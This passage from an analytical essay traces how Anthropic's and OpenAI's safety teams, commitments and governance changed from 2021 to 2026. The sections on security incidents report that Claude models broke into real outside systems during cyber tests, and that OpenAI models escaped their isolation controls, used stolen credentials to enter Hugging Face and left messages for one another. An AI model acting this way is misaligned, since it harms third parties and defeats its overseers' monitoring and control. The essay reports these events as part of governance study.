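Nine months after dropping the promise, Anthropic chose to slow down. Amodei announced on November 30, 2026 that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the announcement came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances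 the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate.

A six-week delay is a real disadvantage in a race this close, so the founders' concern with safety evidently still affects what the company does. But it now does so through decisions that Amodei and his colleagues make case by case, and no binding rule would require a successor to make the same ones.

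### The Trust and the founders' share

Anthropic's other protection against commercial pressure is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. According to The Information, the Trust at one point controlled one of five board seats and was due to control three later. By the time Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, the Trust had the right to elect a majority.

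Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share listing, added a second center of control. A company owned by the seven co-founders would hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on most shareholder matters, including the election of directors whom the Trust does not choose. Public shareholders would divide the other 49.9%. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares. Based on the other share counts in the filing, their combined stake is roughly a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which would not reduce their voting power.

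If most of the founders cannot agree, their share is voted in the same proportions as the public's. The founders' share ends once fewer than three of them have belonged to the holding company for 90 days, so at least five of the seven would have to leave. The Trust's share has no end date.

The strongest sign that founding conditions matter at Anthropic is that its founders owned the company from the start, so they could write protections into its legal structure that a team inside another company can only request. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Alphabet to approve an independent board. Anthropic's founders only had to persuade investors, and two of the largest, Amazon and Google, hold shares that usually carry no vote.

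The Trust's power to act against the founders is less certain. Before the filing, Fortune reported criticism that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the new structure as letting the founders overrule the Trust if employees, who have a separate class of voting shares, support them. On that reading, the Trust would govern the company only after enough founders had left.

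The trustees have also changed. The first five, announced in September 2023, included Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with a long record in national security. Christiano left in April 2024 for a government post testing AI models. By October 2026, the only original trustee left was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization, and one seat was empty. The newer trustees were Richard Fontaine, who leads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

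None of the three successors has a background like Christiano's, which suggests that the first trustees did not leave a strong position imprint. The Trust's formal powers grew over the same period, so its legal position lasted better than its first members' expertise.

### Growth, resignations and the 2026 security incidents

Anthropic is now a very different company from the one its founders started. Mowshowitz puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion and its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Contracts of that size make a long pause far more expensive than it would have been in 2021. He also takes the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models learn to build better models, the development Amodei wants laws to slow.

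Anthropic may have kept its founding aim despite its commercial success. Amodei told Fortune that safety is still the highest priority and that there are "synergies" with sales, because businesses want models they can trust. Where that is true, Anthropic's safety work is weak evidence of imprinting, since any well-run AI company would fund it. Cases where safety and revenue conflict are better evidence. Among these, the delayed release in 2022 and the six-week delay in 2026 suggest that the founding aim has persisted, while the abandoned promise to pause suggests that it has not.

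Some employees doubted that the founding values still governed the company. Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards against misuse, resigned on February 9, 2026. In a public letter, Sharma warned that the world was in peril and said it was hard, both personally and within the organization, to let values govern actions. The letter appeared two weeks before version 3.0 of the policy, so the published change cannot have caused the resignation, although a senior safety researcher may well have known about it in advance. Sharma also described dangers well beyond AI and a wish to do different work. Jacob Coxon left the same year.

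Baron and colleagues found that long-serving employees in Silicon Valley left in unusually large numbers after a change of blueprint. Two departures are too few to show that pattern at a company of Anthropic's size. All seven co-founders were still members of the group that would control the company after the listing, which is remarkable after nearly six years and contrasts sharply with OpenAI. To settle whether the pattern holds at Anthropic, one would compare the share of 2021 hires who left in the year after February 2026 with the share who left in the year before.

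The security incidents bear on the separate question of whether a company founded on safety is good at it. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models' behavior was misaligned because they discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

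People set up the tests badly, and training had not made the models cautious enough to stop when the evidence pointed to real victims. Both failures fall within work that Anthropic has treated as central since its founding. A founding commitment can keep money and talented people in a field for years without ensuring that routine precautions work. The company's response fit its early norms better, since it published its own finding that its models were at fault.

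### Why the founders' presence hides the answer

Some of the Stanford findings are hard to interpret because the founders were still in charge, and Anthropic is an extreme case of the same problem. Its interpretability research continues, but Olah is still there to argue for it. Amodei writes that the company's theory of how to reduce AI risk "remains the same today", but he chose that theory himself. If he had started Anthropic in 2026 with the same beliefs, it might look much as it does now, in which case its history would not explain its current form.

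The changes are slightly more informative than the continuities. The founders dropped the promise to pause within a few years, so it had not become too entrenched for them to undo. But founders may be better than their successors at overturning old arrangements. The Kims found that start-ups change less after losing a founder, so an outsider might have found the promise harder to abandon than Amodei did.

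The even division of shares comes closer to a true imprint. The founders could not easily undo it once they had brought in investors, and it left them with too few ordinary votes to control a public company. The special share in the 2026 filing addresses that problem. This fits the pattern of an early choice limiting later ones, though it concerns who controls Anthropic and has no direct bearing on safety.

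A change of leadership would show whether founding conditions or the founders' own preferences explain Anthropic's safety practices, provided that the departing founders gave up power. A new chief executive working under seven co-founders with 50.1% of the vote would have good reason to continue their policies regardless of personal opinion. The test would be clearer once the founders had lost their voting share and a board chosen mainly by the Trust had appointed a leader from outside the original group. If that leader kept funding interpretability work with no commercial use, published Risk Reports that embarrassed the company and delayed a profitable model without a law requiring it, founding conditions would be a good explanation. If those practices faded within a year or two while the safety work that customers pay for continued, the founders' own preferences had probably been sustaining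 them.

How the founders leave would matter too, as it did for start-ups and magazines. The founding arrangements would be less likely to last under a successor the board chose to make changes than under one who took over after a founder's sudden death.

A smaller test could come earlier, when someone without a founder's standing becomes Responsible Scaling Officer. The first two people to hold the post, McCandlish and then Kaplan, were both co-founders, so the officer who approves releases has had that standing as well as the post's formal powers. Colleagues will either accept a refusal from the new officer or start appealing to the chief executive. If they appeal and usually win, the authority belonged to the founders and never passed to the post under the written policy.

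## OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023 to 2024

Anthropic's founders have stayed in charge of their company. One of OpenAI's founders helped lead its Superalignment team, but he lost his influence less than five months after the team began, and OpenAI closed the team six months later. OpenAI had the same chief executive when the team began and when it closed.

### The goal and the plan

OpenAI created the Superalignment team on July 5, 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave the team's goal as solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". OpenAI thought superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, could arrive within the decade. Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Other groups would continue working on the safety of ChatGPT and the company's other current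 products. OpenAI did not mention giving the team any power over releases, so its mandate was purely for research.

Leike explained the team's plan to Filan in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). The team would build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, check that it was trustworthy, and then run it on a huge scale to work out how to align smarter systems. To test its checks, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models and see whether the checks caught them. Filan objected that a system able to do creative research on misalignment might already be dangerous, in which case the team would have to solve most of the problem before it got any help. Leike thought the team could give the system small, self-contained tasks that needed no long-term goals, but said that only experiments could settle the question.

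Most of the earlier alignment team joined the new one, according to posts by Leike reported in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Superalignment was therefore partly an existing group with a new name, a more senior leader and a much larger claim on the company's computers. OpenAI also wanted to hire machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment.

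### What 20% meant

The plan needed a lot of computing power, or compute, because virtual researchers need more chips to do more work. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

The words "to date" meant the promise was based on OpenAI's compute as of July 2023. Leike told Wiblin later that month that this covered everything OpenAI could already use plus everything it had ordered. He said the commitment was far more than three times what the company had been investing in alignment, and that nobody had forced OpenAI to make it. But he said the compute was for solving the problem, "not necessarily for this particular team". If Superalignment invented a method and another team scaled it up, the other team might use much of the 20%.

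Many people thought the promise was more generous than it was. Wiblin introduced the interview by saying that OpenAI was giving the project over 20% of its computational resources. Salib (2024) later wrote in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that the company had pledged 20% of its computing resources to the team.

Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of capacity in July 2023, and its capacity then doubled every year. The promise of a fifth of the original capacity could mean 20 units every year, or 20 units in total, provided as 5 units a year for four years.

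| Year | Total capacity | Share at 20 units a year | Share at 5 units a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 200 | 10% | 2.5% |
| 3 | 400 | 5% | 1.25% |
| 4 | 800 | 2.5% | 0.6% |

Over the four years, alignment would get 5.3% of OpenAI's capacity on the first reading of the promise and 1.3% on the second. OpenAI could also have satisfied the second reading by providing one unit in each of the first three years and 17 in the last. The team closed in its eleventh month, so under that schedule it could have received almost nothing without OpenAI breaking the promise.

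OpenAI did not say which schedule it meant, which executive would allocate the computers, or what would happen if the team did not get them. No one outside OpenAI had a contract to enforce the promise. The board of OpenAI's nonprofit was best placed to hold executives to it, because the board controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever sat on that board, so in the summer of 2023 the team had more protection than the announcement alone suggested.

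### Refused requests

Four days after the team's closure became public, Fortune published *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), which reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it got its computing power through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for more between budget meetings, but leaders routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. One source said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%.

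OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. All the sources were anonymous, some because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. People close to a disappointed team may also exaggerate how badly others treated it. However, two people said much the same under their own names. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful".

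The team also had a strong competitor for chips inside the company. Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that in mid-2023 an OpenAI project called RLSlow produced the first results that made researchers confident they could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Executives who had just seen those results would have had good reason to give chips to that project, whatever they thought of alignment.

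OpenAI answered the wider criticism in the summer. Senators had asked, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, whether the company would honor the promise and, if so, what steps it was taking or, if not, what percentage it was actually providing. NDTV (2024) reports that OpenAI said it would continue to uphold the promise. Altman then posted that the 20% was for "safety efforts across the entire company".

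OpenAI was right that it had never reserved the computers for one team. It had said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute. But it had promised the computers for superintelligence alignment, and had described making ChatGPT safer as separate, existing work. If all safety work counted toward the 20%, OpenAI could meet the target with projects it would have run anyway.

### Sutskever and the board crisis

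In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. Most of the staff rebelled, Sutskever said he deeply regretted taking part, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever and other directors who had voted against Altman left the board. Kahn's sources said Sutskever never came back to work at OpenAI and had no role in directing the team after that, despite reports that he was still leading it remotely. He officially remained an employee until May.

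The team lost defenders both among its own members and on OpenAI's board. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever had been the only member with enough standing to argue successfully for its computing power. The board had lost the directors most likely to ask whether the company was keeping its promise. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Goldman (*Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024) that three directors focused on AGI safety had gone and that "there was no turning back after that".

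The conflict had started well before the vote. RTÉ reports that Sutskever testified in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, that he had spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman for the directors. If that year ended with the dismissal, it began some eight months before Superalignment did. According to the journalist Karen Hao's reporting, as recounted on Slashdot, Sutskever was losing faith in Altman by the middle of 2023. OpenAI therefore built the team around an executive who was already coming to distrust Altman, whose support the team needed.

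### The resignations and the end of the team

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in mid-May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes their farewells. Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", but Leike said he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities "for quite some time, until we reached a breaking point".

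OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them elsewhere in the company. It told Axios that it had begun integrating the work into its research teams "weeks ago" (*OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands*, 2024). If so, the reorganization started before the two leaders announced their departures and was not simply a response to them.

John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's role. By late August, Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and several others Goldman named had also left. Kokotajlo estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He described the departures as people "individually giving up" rather than a coordinated protest.

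The estimate is useful but rough. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in April, was a public critic of the company and could not speak for everyone's reasons for leaving. He also did not say exactly whom he was counting. Kahn put Superalignment alone at about 25 people in May, which would leave few AGI safety staff on other teams in Kokotajlo's count, so the two men probably differed on who counted as AGI safety staff. Knowing how many people left OpenAI's other research groups in those months would also help in interpreting the estimate.

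Leike left OpenAI and joined Anthropic before the end of May. He said his new team would work on automated alignment research and on helping people supervise AI systems, which had been the core of the Superalignment plan.

### What the team produced

The team's best-known work was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a paper published in December 2023. The researchers wanted to know how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. Nobody had a superintelligent system to test, so the researchers used a weak model in place of the human supervisor. They trained a small model, about as capable as GPT-2, to do a task and had it label new examples. Then they trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, including the mistakes.

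If GPT-4 only imitated its supervisor, it would do no better than the small model. To measure how far it went beyond that, the researchers compared it with a ceiling, the score GPT-4 reached when they trained it on correct labels:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{supervisor's score}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor's score}}$$

If the supervisor scored 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling 90%, the student would recover two-thirds of the gap. In the experiments, GPT-4 did clearly better than its supervisor. When the researchers also trained it to favor its own confident answers, it came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task closest to how OpenAI trained ChatGPT.

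Kahn's source said the shortage of computers had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas. But some of its work came out after the team closed. In June 2024, OpenAI published a paper on a method for finding separate concepts inside GPT-4 and another on a model that helps people spot errors in code written by ChatGPT. Leike is a co-author of both papers, so the projects had presumably started before he left. Kokotajlo also told Goldman that some former members had moved to teams where they could work on similar projects.

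The larger plan survived as well. In *An Alien Mind*, a commentary on Pachocki's essay, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Pachocki as calling alignment the core problem of AI research and saying that developers have steered progress toward self-improving AI and "automated alignment researchers". The goal has not yet been met, and the four years end in July 2027. In an interview that Reed (2026) summarizes, Geoffrey Irving, who led some of OpenAI's early work on human feedback, said that AI companies' alignment plans might work but that compelling evidence was lacking for the step from human-level to superhuman systems.

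### OpenAI's case for spreading the work

OpenAI presented the end of the team as an improvement, arguing that people throughout the company should do safety work, not a separate group. Axios notes that Google and Meta made the same argument when they broke up safety and responsibility teams. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, added that safety needs "a very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn took this to mean more testing of models in development and less theory about future ones.

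A separate safety team can write good papers that the people training models never use. Leike had expected other teams to scale up his team's methods. Superalignment got neither the computing power it had expected nor, as far as anyone has reported, a say over releases. Its experience weighs against the critics' argument that a dedicated team is the best way to get resources and a voice in decisions.

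Spreading the work across departments makes it harder to see. Leike led a team and knew what it had asked for, so he could say publicly that it was short of computing power. Once its members worked in several departments, no single person could make that complaint. Comparing how much computing OpenAI used for superintelligence alignment before and after May 2024 would require the company to publish the figures.

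The Decoder's *OpenAI wipes out its super AI safety team* discusses the less flattering explanation that OpenAI had overestimated the danger and was cutting work it no longer needed. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that people who expect a great evil tend to grow more extreme until their employer marginalizes them. But Schulman thought AGI was possible within two or three years and was open to slowing down if it came early. Salib also rejects the idea that the team was obsolete, arguing that Leike and Sutskever were talented enough to move to other prestigious work at OpenAI if they had stopped believing in alignment. This argument is persuasive for Leike, whose next job was also in alignment, but weaker for Sutskever, who would have had trouble staying under Altman whatever he believed about the risks.

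### Weak from the start or ruined by the crisis

Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to computing power got worse after the board crisis, while one said the problem went back to the team's first days. Both accounts could be true, since access could have been poor from the start and then become worse. All the sources agreed that the team never had anything near 20%.

The team was therefore vulnerable from the beginning, and the crisis removed Sutskever, who might have made up for that weakness. As with DeepMind's ethics board, keeping the promise never became routine. It had no fixed line in the quarterly budget, so someone had to win approval for it again every three months. Without the crisis, Sutskever might have done so often enough to keep the team going for years. But any team in that position is in danger whenever its sponsor resigns, falls ill or quarrels with the chief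 executive.

A more precise promise might not have been enough either. The executives who refused the requests could also have cut a fixed budget, and Anthropic later dropped a much more detailed commitment under pressure from competitors. This supports the rival view that current leaders matter more than founding conditions. The team's newness explains less, because many of its members had already worked together for years.

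This case only weakly tests the second prediction, that a team's first leaders shape what their successors can do. Schulman had standing as a co-founder who had helped create ChatGPT, yet he stayed in Leike's role for less than three months. By then, the role involved overseeing a set of projects rather than the team Leike had led. Nobody inherited Sutskever's influence, just as nobody had inherited Dario Amodei's.

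The timing partly fits the third prediction, that overturning a team's founding arrangements leads people to leave. Sutskever's departure doesn't count as evidence, because it followed from his break with Altman. Leike's counts if OpenAI had already overturned the team's founding terms by refusing it computing power, and the shortage was one of his complaints. The later departures came after the team had closed, as predicted. They included Schulman, who had been at OpenAI from the start, and much more recent recruits, so they only partly fit the Silicon Valley pattern.

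## OpenAI's Preparedness, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a large amount of computing power, but the team had no settled way to get it. The Preparedness team, which began less than four months after Superalignment, soon had a written procedure for judging whether the company's new models were dangerous. AGI Readiness, which gave advice, and Mission Alignment, which promoted the company's mission, had nothing comparable. Sam Altman ran OpenAI when each team began and when it closed or changed, so a change of chief executive cannot explain why Preparedness lasted longer than AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment.

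| Team | Began | Heads | Powers | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | October 2023 | Aleksander Mądry, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, Dylan Scandinaro | Measured dangerous abilities; could not block a release | Disputed (July 2026) |
| AGI Readiness | No clear public date | Miles Brundage | Advised executives and the board | October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | September 2024 | Joshua Achiam | Promoted the mission | Early 2026 |

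### Two teams that ended with their heads

Brundage had been OpenAI's head of policy research before becoming its senior advisor for AGI readiness, so the team probably grew out of older policy work. It studied whether OpenAI and the rest of the world could develop, use and govern very capable AI safely. When Brundage resigned in October 2024, after six years at the company, he said that OpenAI, the other leading developers and the world were not ready. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

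The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, reproduces Brundage's farewell message. OpenAI moved the AGI Readiness team's economists under its new chief economist and assigned everyone else to other teams. Some of the team's projects went to Mission Alignment, which Achiam was then building.

Brundage gave two main reasons for leaving. One was that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had "become too much", although he had helped write several versions of the policy and thought some limits were reasonable. In 2015 OpenAI had strongly encouraged its researchers to publish, so this founding norm had clearly weakened. The other was that he had already told executives and the board much of what he thought the company needed to do. The newsletter suggests they may not have been listening. Brundage did not say that, and OpenAI offered to support his later work. But a team that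 only advises, with no regular decision to contribute to, becomes easy to do without once its head has given most of the advice.

Mission Alignment's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Despite its name, it was not a technical team. Altman announced it on September 25, 2024, the same day Mira Murati said she was leaving. In early 2026 OpenAI moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and made Achiam its "chief futurist". He left the company that July.

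Neither Brundage nor Achiam had a successor, so their teams provide no evidence on whether a first head shapes what later heads can do. OpenAI evidently saw little need for either team without the person who had led it.

### The Preparedness Framework

Preparedness had the more specific task of finding out whether new models had abilities that could lead to a catastrophe. OpenAI (2023) described its work on a Preparedness Framework in a paper dated October 26, written for a British government summit. The newsletter Obsolete dates the team to December, when the first version of the framework came out. Mądry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was the team's first head.

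The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and models acting autonomously. OpenAI rated each from low to critical. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It covers only "severe harm", meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

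Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes an obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected, real-world systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also needs them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

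The decision process has several steps:

1. Staff run automated tests on a model before release and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for deeper tests, such as trials by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed one, the group reviews a second report on the safeguards and recommends what to do.
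4. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision. A committee of the board can review it, and the board can reverse it.

OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members and can decide without them. So although the framework contains a rule that could stop a model, nobody below the chief executive can enforce it. The framework also gives duties to the advisory group, the leadership and the board committee but none to the Preparedness team by name, so on paper the procedure could already run without that team in April 2025.

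The second version was stricter than the first in some respects and looser in others. OpenAI added specific criteria for choosing which risks to track and required written reports on safeguards. But it also removed persuasion from the tracked risks, gave safety drills a lower priority, and allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. In that case OpenAI would have to announce the change, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor.

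Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was pleased to see an update but accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". He pointed to OpenAI's earlier promise to test versions of a model with extra training in risky subjects such as bioengineering. In the new text, OpenAI mentions extra training only as an example of what might suit a model whose weights it plans to publish. The *Financial Times* had also reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, a description the company considered unfair. OpenAI does say in the framework that it releases models more often than before and needs automated tests to keep up.

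### Three heads and a ten-month gap

OpenAI moved Mądry to work on reasoning models in July 2024, after about nine months leading Preparedness. Candela took over, with Tejal Patwardhan managing the daily work. By late March 2025 Candela had given up the post to become, in his own description, an intern on a healthcare team. OpenAI told Obsolete that it had put all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal, and that several teams now shared the preparedness work. Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the post for about five months.

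The procedure stayed in use between Candela's tenure and Scandinaro's. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported in December that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, training them to respond safely to harmful requests, and setting up a council of outside cybersecurity experts.

The three tenures would probably have been short in any senior post, because OpenAI was losing senior people from all over the company. Twelve executives left in about the first eight months of 2026. A position imprint, in which an unusual first holder makes later holders more likely to leave, is a weaker explanation. The job was new, so it had no usual background for Mądry to depart from, and nine months is a short time in which to fix other people's expectations.

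The team's methods offer some support for the second prediction, that the first head shapes what successors can do. Under Mądry's successors, OpenAI continued to measure dangerous abilities against written thresholds, and Candela helped prepare the second version of the framework. The successors did not inherit Mądry's influence so easily. A former senior employee told Obsolete that at one point nobody at OpenAI with a safety-focused job, other than Mądry, had been "empowered at all". If so, his power was personal and did not come with the post, as had been the case with Amodei and Sutskever. Scandinaro probably inherited a smaller job than Mądry's, because the advisory group had taken over governance by then.

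### The 2026 reorganization and the dispute over it

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI changed its safety organization once or twice in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes the undisputed change. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

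The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July and given responsibility for each risk to senior staff in existing teams. CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* quotes Greg Brockman as saying the change would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". But on August 18 a spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain.

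TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) gives both accounts. TNW admits that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, and notes that the *Financial Times* has not withdrawn its report. Both sides agree that different people now handle different risks, but disagree about whether those people are still a team.

OpenAI named no successor to Scandinaro, who had moved to studying the implications of AI that improves itself. A team ordinarily has its own head, so OpenAI's description better fits a set of specialists under a general head of safety. That arrangement was not entirely new, since OpenAI had told Obsolete in April 2025 that several teams shared the work. The *Financial Times* may therefore have reported the end of a team that had been becoming less distinct for more than a year.

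The three areas in OpenAI's statement are the three that the 2025 framework tracks. The company divided the work by the team's written categories, whether or not the team still existed. Those categories were partly a later addition, though. The first version of the framework listed four areas, and only the cyber risks and the biological and chemical risks carried over largely intact.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

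The dispute attracted unusual attention because OpenAI had just disclosed a serious failure. It had been testing how good its models were at cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards to see their full abilities. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of the company's research systems. They also broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, though nobody had told them to target it. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that they used stolen credentials and were looking for information they needed for a task.

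The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says that in May an OpenAI team had already noticed agents from separate tests leaving messages for one another, but that people did not understand the significance at the time.

The Preparedness Framework warned of this kind of danger in 2025, saying that a model able to escape its controls could undermine OpenAI's efforts to manage every other risk. It required protections against misaligned models before any large-scale use inside the company. In practice, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on their main training runs, and had not covered all the other work in which models used tools.

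### Whether the framework worked without a single team

On August 7, 2026, about a week after the reported end of the team, OpenAI concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on August 18 that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model at the Critical level.

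OpenAI said the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing as the model activity being monitored. This figure is unrelated to the 20% once promised to alignment. Because OpenAI accepted these burdens, the case fits the fourth prediction, that written rules outlast organizational units, better than its earlier promise to help a rival, which never required it to give anything up.

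The framework's share of the slowdown is uncertain because OpenAI also gave the Hugging Face intrusion as a reason. Immediately after the intrusion, and before the finding about Astra, OpenAI responded to the intrusion by no longer running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. After August 7, because of the threshold, it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, instead of only during training and tests. OpenAI did not say whether the intrusion or the threshold had led to the two-week pause.

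It is also debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework called for OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate protections for a Critical model. OpenAI kept a large share of the work on Astra paused, but let some training and testing continue under its strictest security requirements, which it was still putting in place. One could defend this by arguing that Astra had only possibly crossed the threshold in August, or that the new requirements were the specification the rule demanded. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, and it was still promising that update when Astra reached it.

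The people who wrote the framework had not all left yet, either. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reports that David Robinson led the drafting of the current version, and Robinson still worked at OpenAI in August. A week was also too short for the specialists who had worked on preparedness to lose their knowledge or for new managers to change their priorities. They may have done most of the testing of Astra before the reorganization. The August decision shows that the procedure survived the reorganization, but not that it would work as well after several years without a central team.

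The law is another reason for the rules to last. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet requirements in California and the European Union. Its highest level for cyber risk has almost the same wording as the Critical threshold of 2025, and OpenAI (2026) called the older framework "the foundation" of its approach. The new document also restored a version of the persuasion category, which the company had dropped a year earlier. The category is now called "harmful manipulation", and OpenAI says its approach to it is still exploratory. Since a developer that must publish such rules cannot simply abandon them, their survival after 2026 will be weaker evidence of imprinting than their survival before then.

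### Dismissals, a resignation and new safeguards

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said the three had violated its policies on sensitive information and that the decision was not about "safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers denied misconduct in an open letter. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says they addressed it to the Safety Advisory Group, the board's safety committee and the company's Mission Advisory Council.

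Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, and Korbak said talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI systems and, according to the letter, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

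Without knowing what information the three shared, outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI was enforcing an old rule or punishing people for doing their jobs. Achiam, who had left by then, did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose every technical secret, but he too said the type of information was crucial in deciding whether such a damaging step was justified. The effect on other employees does not depend on who was right. According to the letter, the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to work in ways that had been normal until the week before. If so, OpenAI changed an established norm without reorganizing anything.

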